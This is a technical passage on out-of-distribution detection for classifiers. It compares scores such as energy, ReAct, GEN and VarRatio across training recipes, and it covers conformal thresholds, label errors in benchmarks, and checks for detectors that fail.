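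This likely caused the feature changes that Krumpl and colleagues measured. With MixUp and CutMix, feature vectors became shorter and varied less than in the baseline. With TorchVision 2, they shrank much further, and the share of activations near zero rose more than a hundredfold. ID and OOD inputs then overlapped more in their largest logits. The table shows FPR95 for pictures of plants and animals from iNaturalist.

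| Recipe | Maximum logit | ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

ReAct relies on ID images activating units evenly and OOD images causing spikes. The new recipes change that pattern, so clipping no longer removes mainly OOD activity.

The nearest-neighbor score, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM held up better. They compare an input with statistics from the same network's training data. If a training recipe halves the length of every feature vector, it also halves the stored training vectors, so the two remain comparable. Krumpl and colleagues found the same split between detectors in a smaller test on four vision transformers.

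*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) provides a second comparison, using two ResNet-50 versions from torchvision, V1 and V2, which differ only in their training recipe. The table gives AUROC and FPR95, averaged over two near and three far OOD sets. For the scores marked with an asterisk, Lee and Kang chose the setting on the test sets, which makes the results for those scores look better than they should.

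| Score | V1 | V2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 81.1 / 68.9 | 77.5 / 72.1 |
| Energy | 83.6 / 65.2 | 52.5 / 95.9 |
| ReAct* | 86.9 / 50.7 | 54.3 / 95.5 |
| GEN* | 84.3 / 65.9 | 83.3 / 64.2 |
| Nearest neighbors* | 82.4 / 60.5 | 81.2 / 66.4 |
| ViM* | 84.4 / 57.8 | 82.0 / 53.2 |
| Mahalanobis with normalized features | 84.9 / 53.3 | 87.6 / 51.9 |

Energy and ReAct fell almost to chance on V2, while GEN lost only one point of AUROC. Unlike the other two, GEN does not depend on the overall level of the logits. The V2 recipe therefore seems to make mainly that level less useful for detection, while preserving much of the information in the differences between class logits.

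### Predicting a shortlist from neural collapse

If the geometry of the features decides which scores work, measuring it might be enough to choose one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested this with eight measurements of neural collapse, all computed from training data:

- One compares how widely features spread within classes with how widely they spread between classes.
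- Two show how unequal the class means are in length, and how unequal the head weights are.
- Two show how unequal the angles between class means are, and the angles between head weights.
- Two show how far those angles are from the widest possible even spacing.
- One shows how far the head weights differ from the class means.

They used these numbers as follows:

1. Train VGG-13 networks on four small image datasets with three training methods, and test 22 scores on near, mid and far OOD data.
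2. For each combination of dataset, training method and OOD group, find the scores that statistical tests can't distinguish from the best one.
3. For each score, fit a logistic regression that predicts from the eight measurements whether the score belongs to this leading group.
4. Measure a new network and shortlist every score with a predicted probability of at least 0.5.

The first step requires OOD data, but the fourth can be done without OOD data for the new network or knowledge of what kind of OOD input to expect.

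Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied the finished predictor to ResNet-18 networks trained on the same datasets with the same methods. They rated each shortlist by its regret, the gap in AUGRC between the best score on the list and the best of all 22. AUGRC is an error measure that averages over all thresholds. The best single score to use everywhere was CTM, which is based on the cosine between an input's features and typical features of a class.

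| Choice | Near | Mid | Far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Always CTM | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |

The predicted shortlist cut regret by 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM, but the shortlists contain about eight scores, and regret counts only the best of them. A random list of eight also beats CTM by this measure. Compared with random lists, the predicted shortlist cut regret by 36% on near and mid OOD data and by 65% on far OOD data. The user still has to pick one of the eight scores without OOD data, and the test doesn't measure how good that choice would be.

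Another difficulty with the method is that someone with only one classifier can't standardize the measurements as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did. They used the average and spread over a group of networks, separately for each architecture.

The predictor also seems to work only between similar convolutional networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predictor's. On classifiers built on self-supervised features, the predictor failed for far OOD data.

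The patterns behind the predictor may be more useful than its shortlists. In the strongly collapsed VGG-13 networks, energy and the maximum logit performed best on near OOD data, while CTM, fDBD and NNGuide performed best on far OOD data. In the weakly collapsed transformers, the best scores were mostly those that, like ViM, measure the part of the features outside their main directions. On the ImageNet models, the Mahalanobis distance with normalized features was most often the best score, in 34% of cases. These are correlations, and networks with different degrees of collapse also differ in other ways.

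### Tuning a detector on OOD data from elsewhere

A more common approach is to tune the detector on some OOD data. Xu and colleagues chose SCALE's percentile this way, and Zhu and colleagues tuned Unleashing Mask on images of house numbers. Some researchers go further and fit a whole detector to separate ID from OOD examples, usually testing it on other images from the same OOD dataset. This rules out memorization of individual images, but a detector that has only learned to recognize textures, for instance, will still pass.

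Lee and Kang measured how much this matters by fitting each detector twice. For the usual result on textures, they fitted it to half of the texture images and tested it on the other half. For the held-out result, they fitted it to images from all the other OOD datasets and tested it on the same texture images. They repeated this for every OOD dataset and call the average difference between the two results "inflation". The table gives AUROC for 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures, with the usual result first and the held-out second.

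| Fitted to OOD data | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 89.13 / 89.13 | 80.84 / 80.84 |
| One constant, using a designated validation set | 89.40 / 89.41 | 80.74 / 80.73 |
| One constant, using the test dataset's other half | 89.91 / 89.39 | 82.28 / 80.75 |
| Linear score on 13 summary values | 92.09 / 90.15 | 85.23 / 80.42 |
| Linear score on all features | 98.91 / 91.65 | 94.51 / 74.70 |

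On ImageNet, the linear score on all features appears to gain 9.78 points compared with fitting nothing, but it gains only 2.52 on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.67 points becomes a loss of 6.14. FPR95 changes even more, rising from 5% to 35% on ImageNet and from 26% to 80% on CIFAR-100. A developer relying on the usual check would expect the CIFAR-100 detector to accept about a quarter of OOD inputs, but it would accept about four fifths of those from an unseen dataset.

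Lee and Kang replaced the linear score with neural networks of up to 540,000 parameters, using the same 13 summary values. The usual ImageNet result rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the held-out result stayed close to 90%, so this isn't ordinary overfitting from too many parameters.

It matters more whether the detector's features show which class an input resembles. Suppose the three-animal classifier places most trucks closer to horse than to cat or dog. A detector fitted on trucks can learn to treat closeness to horse as a sign that an input is OOD, which doesn't help with an OOD dataset that lies near cat. It can't learn this if it receives the three distances sorted from smallest to largest, without class names. Lee and Kang fitted linear scores to sorted and unsorted distances. On ImageNet, inflation was 3.1 points with sorted distances and 8.3 with unsorted ones. On CIFAR-100, it was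 6.8 and 16.8 points, respectively. Unsorted distances produced more inflation on all 17 networks.

They also derived a formula for the effect. Let Δ_t be the shift from the average ID input to the average input in OOD dataset t, measured in units of the data's normal variation. A linear score fitted to dataset t points along Δ_t and separates it from ID data by the full length ‖Δ_t‖. A score fitted to the other datasets points along their average shift, at an angle θ_t to Δ_t, and achieves only ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t. The loss is

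‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

The average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide class identity and 0.42 for those that reveal it. With a shift of length 2, the usual AUROC would be 92% in both cases, but the AUROC on an unseen dataset would be 90% with the first cosine and 72% with the second. The formula assumes a linear score and equal covariance for ID and OOD data, but its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses on ImageNet.

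Fitting the detector to more OOD datasets reduces inflation but does not eliminate it. With unsorted distances on ImageNet, inflation fell from 13.7 points with one other dataset to 8.3 with four.

### When one tuned constant is safe

Choosing a single constant on a designated validation set did not inflate results on either benchmark. The constant sets the relative weight of two terms in a score, the distance to the nearest class and the variance of the distances to all classes. Lee and Kang conclude that the usual practice is sound for one constant.

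This conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. In each benchmark, the designated validation set was also one of the test sets, although tuning and testing used different images. Zero inflation means only that the validation set was as good a source for the constant as the other OOD sets, not that tuning helped. The tuned score was just 0.3 points better than the untuned one on ImageNet and 0.1 points worse on CIFAR-100.

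Results can be more sensitive to other settings, such as ReAct's clipping percentile. Lee and Kang also tried Mondal and colleagues' alternative of holding out some ID classes and retraining. On CIFAR-100, it did worse than the untuned score, and the chosen constant varied tenfold depending on which classes they held out.

Copying the constant from a published network is no safer, because the best value can differ between networks. For the two torchvision networks, it was 0.076 on V1 and 0.007 on V2.

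### VarRatio, a score without a constant

The untuned score in these comparisons is VarRatio, which Lee and Kang designed as a reference point for measuring inflation. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance d_c from an input's normalized features to each class mean. With the sign reversed so that higher means more likely ID, it is

S_VarRatio(x) = log Var_c(d_c) − log min_c d_c

where Var_c is the variance over the classes. A familiar input is close to one class and far from most others, so its distances vary a lot. An input that fits no class tends to be about equally far from all of them.

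Suppose the distances to cat, dog and horse are 4, 16 and 19 for one input and 4, 6 and 8 for another. The ordinary Mahalanobis score is −4 for both. The distances have variances of 42 and 2.67, so VarRatio scores the inputs 2.35 and −0.41, ranking the first as more familiar.

Because the formula takes a ratio, it needs no constant to balance the two parts. Multiplying every distance by the same number adds the same amount to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Giving both logarithms equal weight is still a choice. Lee and Kang tuned that weight and a related constant on the test sets themselves, and gained only half a point of AUROC on average.

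The next table gives AUROC and FPR95, averaged over the same networks and all OOD sets. Asterisks again mark settings chosen on the test sets.

| Score | ImageNet-1K | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 82.0 / 61.5 | 76.0 / 82.1 |
| Energy | 75.8 / 63.4 | 77.5 / 80.7 |
| GEN* | 86.0 / 53.1 | 77.8 / 80.6 |
| Nearest neighbors* | 84.2 / 57.4 | 79.4 / 75.9 |
| ViM* | 85.5 / 52.1 | 79.3 / 75.4 |
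| Mahalanobis with normalized features | 87.3 / 46.2 | 79.3 / 73.3 |
| VarRatio | 89.1 / 41.8 | 80.7 / 72.8 |

Most of VarRatio's lead over the normalized Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet comes from three convolutional networks. It led by 9.4 points on MobileNetV3, 3.9 on ResNet-18 and 3.2 on ResNet-50 V1, but by no more than about half a point on the other eight networks. The lowest average matters to someone who can't test the choice of score, and VarRatio's lowest on any ImageNet network was 81%, compared with 53% for energy. But on near OOD data for CIFAR-100 it reached only 76.5%, below GEN's 78.9% and MSP's 78.1%. The comparison doesn't include SCALE, ASH or GRAM.

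### A procedure for choosing

When the training recipe is known, the choice can follow from it:

1. If the classifier is a convolutional network trained with ordinary cross-entropy and one unmixed label per picture, SCALE with its published setting is a good choice for far OOD inputs. VarRatio is a reasonable alternative if the training data are available. No direct comparison decides between them.
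2. If the recipe includes MixUp, CutMix or label smoothing, avoid energy, the maximum logit and methods that edit activations. Use VarRatio or the normalized Mahalanobis distance. The same applies to vision transformers.
3. If the classifier is a small convolutional network and the expected inputs closely resemble its classes, prefer GEN or MSP. Prefer MSP or GEN also when the detector should catch misclassified ID inputs.

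When the recipe is unknown, it is safer to assume that it included mixed or smoothed labels. On ResNet-50 V1, choosing VarRatio instead of ReAct costs nothing, since VarRatio is slightly better there. On V2, choosing ReAct instead of VarRatio costs 33 points of AUROC. Two checks on ID data can show whether SCALE or ReAct is worth considering:

1. Compare the classifier's average top probability with its accuracy on held-out ID inputs. In the 56-model study, calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, was 4% for the baseline, 20% for MixUp and 41% for TorchVision 2. All 11 networks with an error above 10% had an average AUROC below 87%. A small error proves little, because some networks with an error of about 3% also detected OOD inputs poorly.
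2. Average each unit's activation over ID inputs. If the averages differ widely between units, or most activations are close to zero, the pattern that ReAct relies on is missing.

If both checks look normal, the first rule for known recipes is a reasonable guess. Otherwise, VarRatio or the normalized Mahalanobis distance is a better choice, but both need the training data. If a downloaded classifier comes without that data, GEN with γ = 0.1 is the safest of the logit scores, because it kept most of its performance on the recipe that ruined the energy score.

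## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

The scores described so far only rank inputs. A detector also needs a threshold λ, and it flags any input that scores below λ. ID data alone are enough to set λ, because λ only has to control how often the detector flags ID inputs. The usual method is to run the classifier on held-out ID inputs and choose λ so that 5% of their scores fall below it.

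### Why training scores mislead

Training examples are a poor reference for setting the threshold because the network was fitted to them. Their features lie closer to the class means than those of new pictures of the same classes, and their logits tend to be larger. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training pictures is therefore too strict for new ones. Suppose the 5th percentile of the energy scores is 8 for training pictures and 6 for new ones. A detector with λ = 8 will then flag far more than 5% of new pictures of cats, dogs and horses.

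Scores that store training data add a second problem. In a nearest-neighbor detector, for example, each training picture is its own closest neighbor, at a distance of zero. The inputs used to set λ should not also be used to build the score, which includes estimating the class means and covariance and choosing the settings.

### Conformal p-values

With a small correction for sample size, this method comes with a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new input x with n held-out ID inputs by computing

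p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores ≤ S(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate its owner will accept. With 99 held-out scores and α = 0.05, the detector flags an input if four of those scores are at or below the input's score, because p is then 0.05. If five are, p rises to 0.06 and the detector accepts the input. The threshold is therefore the fifth-lowest held-out score. With fewer than 19 held-out inputs, p is always above 0.05, so the detector would flag nothing.

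The guarantee is that a new ID input will be flagged with probability at most α. It requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n held-out scores and the new score is equally likely. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, and only the lowest five trigger an alarm. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. A thousand frames from ten videos aren't equivalent to a thousand independent images, and a new camera can break exchangeability altogether. *ConfHit* (2026) also requires the score to be trained independently of the held-out data.

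The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed OOD inputs. It holds for any score, even a random number, which would flag 5% of both ID and OOD inputs. Also, p is not the probability that an input is ID, because that probability also depends on how common OOD inputs are.

The bound is also an average over all the held-out sets someone might have drawn. For one particular set, Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the real false-alarm rate, assuming continuous scores:

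Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down

With α = 0.05 and 99 held-out inputs, the real false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points across held-out sets, and it exceeds 8% for about one set in eleven. With 999 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Lower target rates need more data, and at α = 0.01 the real rate can still exceed 1.5% with 1,600 held-out inputs.

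Someone who needs more certainty can raise the p-values so that they are valid for, say, 90% of held-out sets. With 1,000 held-out inputs, one such adjustment raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038, so the detector flags fewer inputs, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

### One threshold for different kinds of input

An overall false-alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between groups of inputs. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) studied networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and classify its contents. They grouped the boxes by size and whether they touched the edge of the picture. With a single threshold set for 5% false alarms on driving scenes, the rate ranged from 0% in one group to 36.6% in another.

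Ranking each box only against ID boxes from its own group narrowed the range to between 2.6% and 5.3%. It also raised AUROC from 74% to 92% on a set of everyday photographs. AUROC can rise because a score that is normal for a small box may be very unusual for a large one, and a shared threshold does not account for this difference.

For an image classifier, the groups might be cameras, hospitals or picture sizes. The detector requires the group of each new input, and each group needs its own held-out examples, preferably hundreds.

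Lee, Park and Kang took their reference boxes from the network's training pictures, but not from the ones they used for the class means. Using validation pictures, they estimated that the false-alarm rate could exceed its nominal level by up to 5.2 percentage points in the worst group. With a nominal level of 5%, that would roughly double the false alarms, so pictures held out from training are safer.

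### How many alarms are right?

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are OOD. At the chosen threshold, the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and 40% of OOD inputs (an FPR95 of 40%). It therefore flags 60 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs. Only 60 of the 555 flagged inputs, about 11%, are OOD.

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are, even though the detector stays the same:

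| Share of inputs that are OOD | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 6 | about 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |

The detector is still useful in the 1% case, because only 40 of the 9,445 inputs it accepts are OOD, which is 0.4% instead of the original 1%. Whether that justifies 495 false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system asks the user for another photograph, a false alarm is a minor inconvenience. If a specialist has to examine each flagged input, about nine in ten examinations will be wasted, and the specialist may start to ignore the alarms.

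The 95% in FPR95 is a convention for comparing papers and may not suit a particular system. Suppose a lower threshold accepts 99% of ID inputs and catches 30 OOD inputs instead of 60. False alarms fall from 495 to 99, and 23% of alarms are now correct. The change avoids 396 false alarms but misses 30 more OOD inputs, so it is worthwhile if a miss does less harm than about 13 false alarms.

A team without OOD data can't do this calculation in advance, because it doesn't know how many inputs will be OOD or what share of them the detector will catch. It can instead set α based on how many alarms it can handle. If it can review about 100 false alarms per 10,000 inputs, it can set α to 1%. Its reviews will then give a first estimate of how many alarms are correct.

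When inputs arrive in batches, the detector can limit the share of false alarms among all alarms. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, works as follows for m inputs:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the share of false alarms the owner will tolerate.
3. Flag the k inputs with the lowest p-values.

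Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of false alarms stays below q, even though all the p-values depend on the same held-out set. This guarantee again holds on average over held-out sets. To flag 60 of 10,000 inputs with q = 10%, the 60th p-value must be at most 0.0006, which requires at least 1,666 held-out inputs. The OOD inputs must also score lower than nearly all ID inputs. If they don't, the procedure flags few inputs or none.

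### The common test protocol

Only a test on OOD examples can show how many OOD inputs a detector misses. Using them for this doesn't break the rule against outlier data, as long as the score, its settings and the threshold are already fixed. Most papers now follow the protocol of OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues:

1. Divide the ID images left over from training into a validation set and a test set. For ImageNet-1K, these contain 5,000 and 45,000 images.
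2. Test on several OOD datasets and report the average AUROC separately for near and far ones. The ImageNet-1K near group contains two sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. The far group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.
3. Choose any settings on a separate OOD validation set.
4. Train each network three times and report the spread. The exception is ImageNet-1K, where the benchmark uses published networks.

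The first version of OpenOOD used a single training run, which is risky for some scores. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of near-OOD AUROC over three runs was 0.25 points for MSP, 2.4 for the Mahalanobis score and 4.8 for GRAM. The owner of a finished classifier can't retrain it, but can repeat the test while varying any other random choices, such as which examples are stored for a nearest-neighbor score.

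The size of the test set also affects how reliable a measured AUROC is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) applied a finite-sample correction to OpenOOD results. At 99% confidence, the corrected AUROC was roughly one or two points lower, a drop as large as many published differences between detectors.

Zhang and colleagues also left out two older test sets with obvious image artifacts, because a detector could flag those images by their artifacts rather than by their new classes.

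### Trained classes hidden in OOD test sets

Many OOD test sets contain images of classes the network was trained on. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) looked for objects from ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes in 400 random images from each of its common OOD test sets.

| OOD test set | Images showing a trained class |
| --- | --- |
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
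| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlap between the class lists. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". Others are accidental, such as a zebra among the pictures of striped textures.

These errors limit the score that even a perfect detector could get. If the misplaced images in SSB-hard score like ordinary ID images, a detector that ranks every true OOD image below every ID image would have an AUROC of 79% (0.584 + 0.416/2) and an FPR95 of about 40%. The best detector on an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 78% on OpenOOD's near group, half of which is SSB-hard. Part of the apparent difficulty of near OOD detection may therefore come from wrong labels, and the results on NINCO alone are more informative than the group average.

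The errors also make weaker detectors look better. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer confidently recognized oranges in the background. Oranges are a trained class, but this counted as a mistake. A ResNet-50 missed the oranges and predicted a wrong class with low confidence, which counted as correctly detecting an OOD input. Removing such pictures from the Species sample lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 26 points with MSP and by 33 with the Mahalanobis score.

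Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO as a replacement, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and dropped it if it showed a class the classifier was trained on or if they were unsure. On this cleaner set, many detectors did not consistently improve on MSP across networks. Only relative Mahalanobis distance and scores based on cosine similarity did so fairly reliably.

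They recommend reporting results for each class, because an average can hide complete failures. Their best detector, a Mahalanobis score on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 84% of the donuts, which it often confused with bagels.

Anyone building a test for their own classifier can copy this procedure on a smaller scale. A few hundred hand-checked pictures probably make a better test than thousands chosen only because their labels differ from the trained classes.

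### Separating new classes from changed conditions

Even with clean labels, a detector can separate OOD pictures from ID pictures without recognizing anything new if the two sets come from different websites or cameras. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) reduces this difference by taking 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from. It leaves out all living things (whose categories overlap in confusing ways), broader and narrower versions of the trained classes, and classes that people can't tell apart by eye, such as viola and violin.

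The table gives AUROC averaged over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The first two columns use ordinary ImageNet-1K pictures as ID data. In the last column, the ID data are sketches of the trained classes, so a good detector should accept the sketches and flag the photographs of new classes.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, with sketches as ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
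| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| Nearest neighbors | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 |

ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but does slightly worse than MSP on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine scores tested beat MSP by as much as one point. With sketches as ID data, every score did worse than chance: sketches of known objects usually received more OOD-like scores than photographs of new objects.

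The two OOD sets also contain different classes, so the way the images were collected may not explain the whole loss. In a second, more convincing experiment, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used a separate network to find restyled pictures of known classes and photographs of new classes that were equally similar to the training images. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the restyled pictures more easily. However, the experiment left out animals and plants, so it provides little evidence about cases like the donkey.

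A developer can run the same comparison with two test sets, one of new classes photographed with the same equipment as the training data and one of known classes under changed conditions. If the detector flags a larger share of the second set, it mainly detects changed conditions.

### Synthetic unit tests

Simple artificial images can expose faults that tests with photographs don't reveal. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 kinds, including plain black, white and grey, with 400 images of each. A detector fails on a kind if it accepts more than 10% of those images as in-distribution. They leave these results out of the averages.

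ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image. MSP flagged them all but failed another test, accepting 60% of the images.

A covered lens or a broken camera can produce a black image, so this fault matters in practice. Normalizing the features can fix the Mahalanobis score, but each combination of network and score still needs its own check, which takes only minutes.

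### Two field tests from 2026

Results on standard benchmarks may not carry over to a specialized classifier. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to sort 15,675 photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. Its accuracy averaged 93% across the classes. The OOD sets were cars, textures and flowers.

In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 40 existing detectors on a classifier that distinguishes two types of lung cancer. A large pretrained pathology model turned each microscope slide into a list of numbers, which a ResNet-18 trained on 1,293 slides then classified. The full study used more than 14,700 slides from five sources. The pancreas and brain tumor slides in the table come from the same source as the lung slides, so the detectors are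 less likely to have been responding to differences between laboratories.

The table compares AUROC in these tests with OpenOOD's results for an ImageNet-1K ResNet-50.

| Test | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenOOD, near | 76.0 | 75.9 | 55.4 | 72.1 |
| OpenOOD, far | 85.2 | 89.5 | 74.3 | 92.7 |
| Apple leaves, flowers as OOD (near) | 41.5 | 40.4 | – | – |
| Apple leaves, cars as OOD (far) | 48.2 | 51.6 | – | – |
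| Apple leaves, textures as OOD (far) | 77.5 | 77.7 | – | – |
| Lung slides, pancreas tumors as OOD (near) | 80.9 | 80.4 | 91.1 | 87.4 |
| Lung slides, brain tumors as OOD (far) | 77.5 | 76.6 | 94.9 | 86.4 |

On the apple leaves, MSP and energy were no better than chance at detecting cars, and they scored most flowers as more in-distribution than real leaves. At the usual threshold, MSP accepted every car and every flower. In OpenOOD, by contrast, MSP on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 88% on near-OOD data and 91% on far-OOD data. The five leaf classes differ only in small details, so telling them apart probably didn't require the network to learn features that distinguish a leaf from a car.

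The features still held a usable signal. In the same classifier, the average cosine distance to the five nearest training examples detected flowers with an AUROC of 81%. (Shah's text gives 58% for MSP in this comparison, while the table of results gives 41.5%. Both are far below 81%.)

On the lung slides, the Mahalanobis score was the best of the four, although it is the worst of them in OpenOOD. Its advantage depended on which model turned the slides into numbers. When Kahya and colleagues switched to a pathology model that works on small patches of each slide, the score's AUROC fell from 91% to 62% on pancreas tumors and from 95% to 74% on brain tumors. Conditions within the lung were harder to detect even with the original slide-level model, with an AUROC of 72% on one group of non-cancerous changes and 80% on rare lung cancers. Kahya and colleagues' own method did better in all these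 tests, but it compares slides with written descriptions of the diseases and doesn't use the trained classifier.

The division into near and far did not predict which inputs were hard to detect in either study. Flowers and cars were about equally hard to detect with the leaf classifier, and MSP did slightly worse on brain tumors than on pancreas tumors, which were more similar to the training data.

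Results can be even worse on data other than images. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had no OOD labels had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. These models don't sort inputs into classes, so the result is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

The best detector also varies between models that match images with text. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared five detectors for such models, and the best one changed in 7 of 13 test settings. A small test on inputs from the intended setting is therefore better evidence than a published ranking.

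### Signs of a faulty detector

Some faults become visible only when someone inspects the inputs that the detector flags. For example, its false alarms may mostly be ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 held-out inputs, and 45 of the detector's 50 false alarms are among those 100, the detector is mainly finding classification errors. This can be checked by comparing the scores of misclassified ID inputs with those of OOD test inputs. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the scores don't separate the two groups.

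Misclassified inputs can also make an improvement look more useful than it is. The maximum logit beat MSP by 0.7 points on ImageNet-OOD, but Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that it ranked the new-class images almost exactly as MSP did. Its advantage came from giving higher scores to ID images that the classifier had mislabelled. When the researchers counted those images as inputs to flag, MSP was ahead by 2.8 points.

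A second sign is a score that varies with a picture's resolution, color or source. Resizing or recompressing held-out ID pictures shouldn't change their scores much. In one example from Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier 98% confident in the right answer. But ViM scored the original picture above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images and the zoomed picture above only 62%.

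Color can have a similar effect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) labelled the colors of foreign objects and marks in 11,355 images, including pictures of skin lesions. Detectors were usually better at finding the difficult objects and marks when these were similar in color to the part of the image the classifier relies on. Changing the colors artificially confirmed that color was responsible.

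Two further checks reveal whether a test set rewards recognizing the source:

1. Score parts of the pictures that contain no object. Lee, Park and Kang did this with empty background boxes, for which the AUROC between ID and OOD pictures should be 50%. It was within six points of that in three of their four tests. In the fourth it was 73.5%, so the detector could partly tell the two collections apart from the background.
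2. Run the detector on a copy of the network with random weights, for which no picture is more familiar than another. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that detectors on such networks still flagged blurred pictures and accepted noisy ones, while the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed close to 50%. A value far from 50% means that the two sets differ in simple ways that have nothing to do with the trained classes.

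The third sign, which appears only after deployment, is a false-alarm rate that drifts from the level originally set. A new camera, season or group of users can lower the scores of ordinary ID inputs, and the conformal guarantee no longer applies. If the rate in the base-rate example rose from 5% to 15%, there would be 1,485 false alarms, and only about 4% of all alarms would be correct. A falling rate is also a warning, because whatever raises the scores of ID inputs may also raise those of OOD inputs.

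The total number of alarms is easy to monitor, but it can rise because more OOD inputs are arriving or because the ID inputs have changed. Someone has to label a random sample of recent inputs to find out which. If the ID inputs have changed, fresh ID examples can be used to set a new threshold.

Fisher's method, a common way to test a whole batch by combining its p-values, assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values all depend on the same held-out set. Bates and colleagues calculated that, for large samples, a 5% test using Fisher's method on a batch three times the size of the held-out set would give a false alarm 20.5% of the time. They provide a corrected version, which is the one to use for monitoring.

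## What a classifier trained on known classes cannot reveal

A detector can pass every check in the previous section and still accept an OOD input that the classifier represents just like one of its own classes. Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve this, because existing scores don't measure whether an input comes from a new class. Feature scores measure whether an input's features are unusual for the training data, and logit scores measure whether the classifier's choice of label is uncertain. An input can come from a new class without having unusual features or an uncertain label, and an ID input can have both.

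### Uncertain labels on familiar pictures

Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these pictures and compared them with pictures of new classes from ImageNet-OOD. Logit scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A picture of a dog next to a cat makes the classifier's prediction uncertain, even though both classes are known.

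The opposite error occurs when the classifier is confident about something new. A small network trained only on cars and trucks classified pictures of dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. Several larger networks, trained on ImageNet, were as confident about striped textures as about ID pictures, so logit scores separated the two at close to chance. (Some of these texture images do show a trained class, such as the zebra that Bitterwolf and colleagues found.) Across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD sets, MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD inputs at the usual threshold.

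Li and colleagues also tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on its own data was 96%. At the usual threshold, logit scores accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions, and 83% to 88% of pairs from one based on questions about Wikipedia articles. The caption dataset uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting those pairs may be correct. The Wikipedia dataset is better evidence of a failure because it belongs to a different task.

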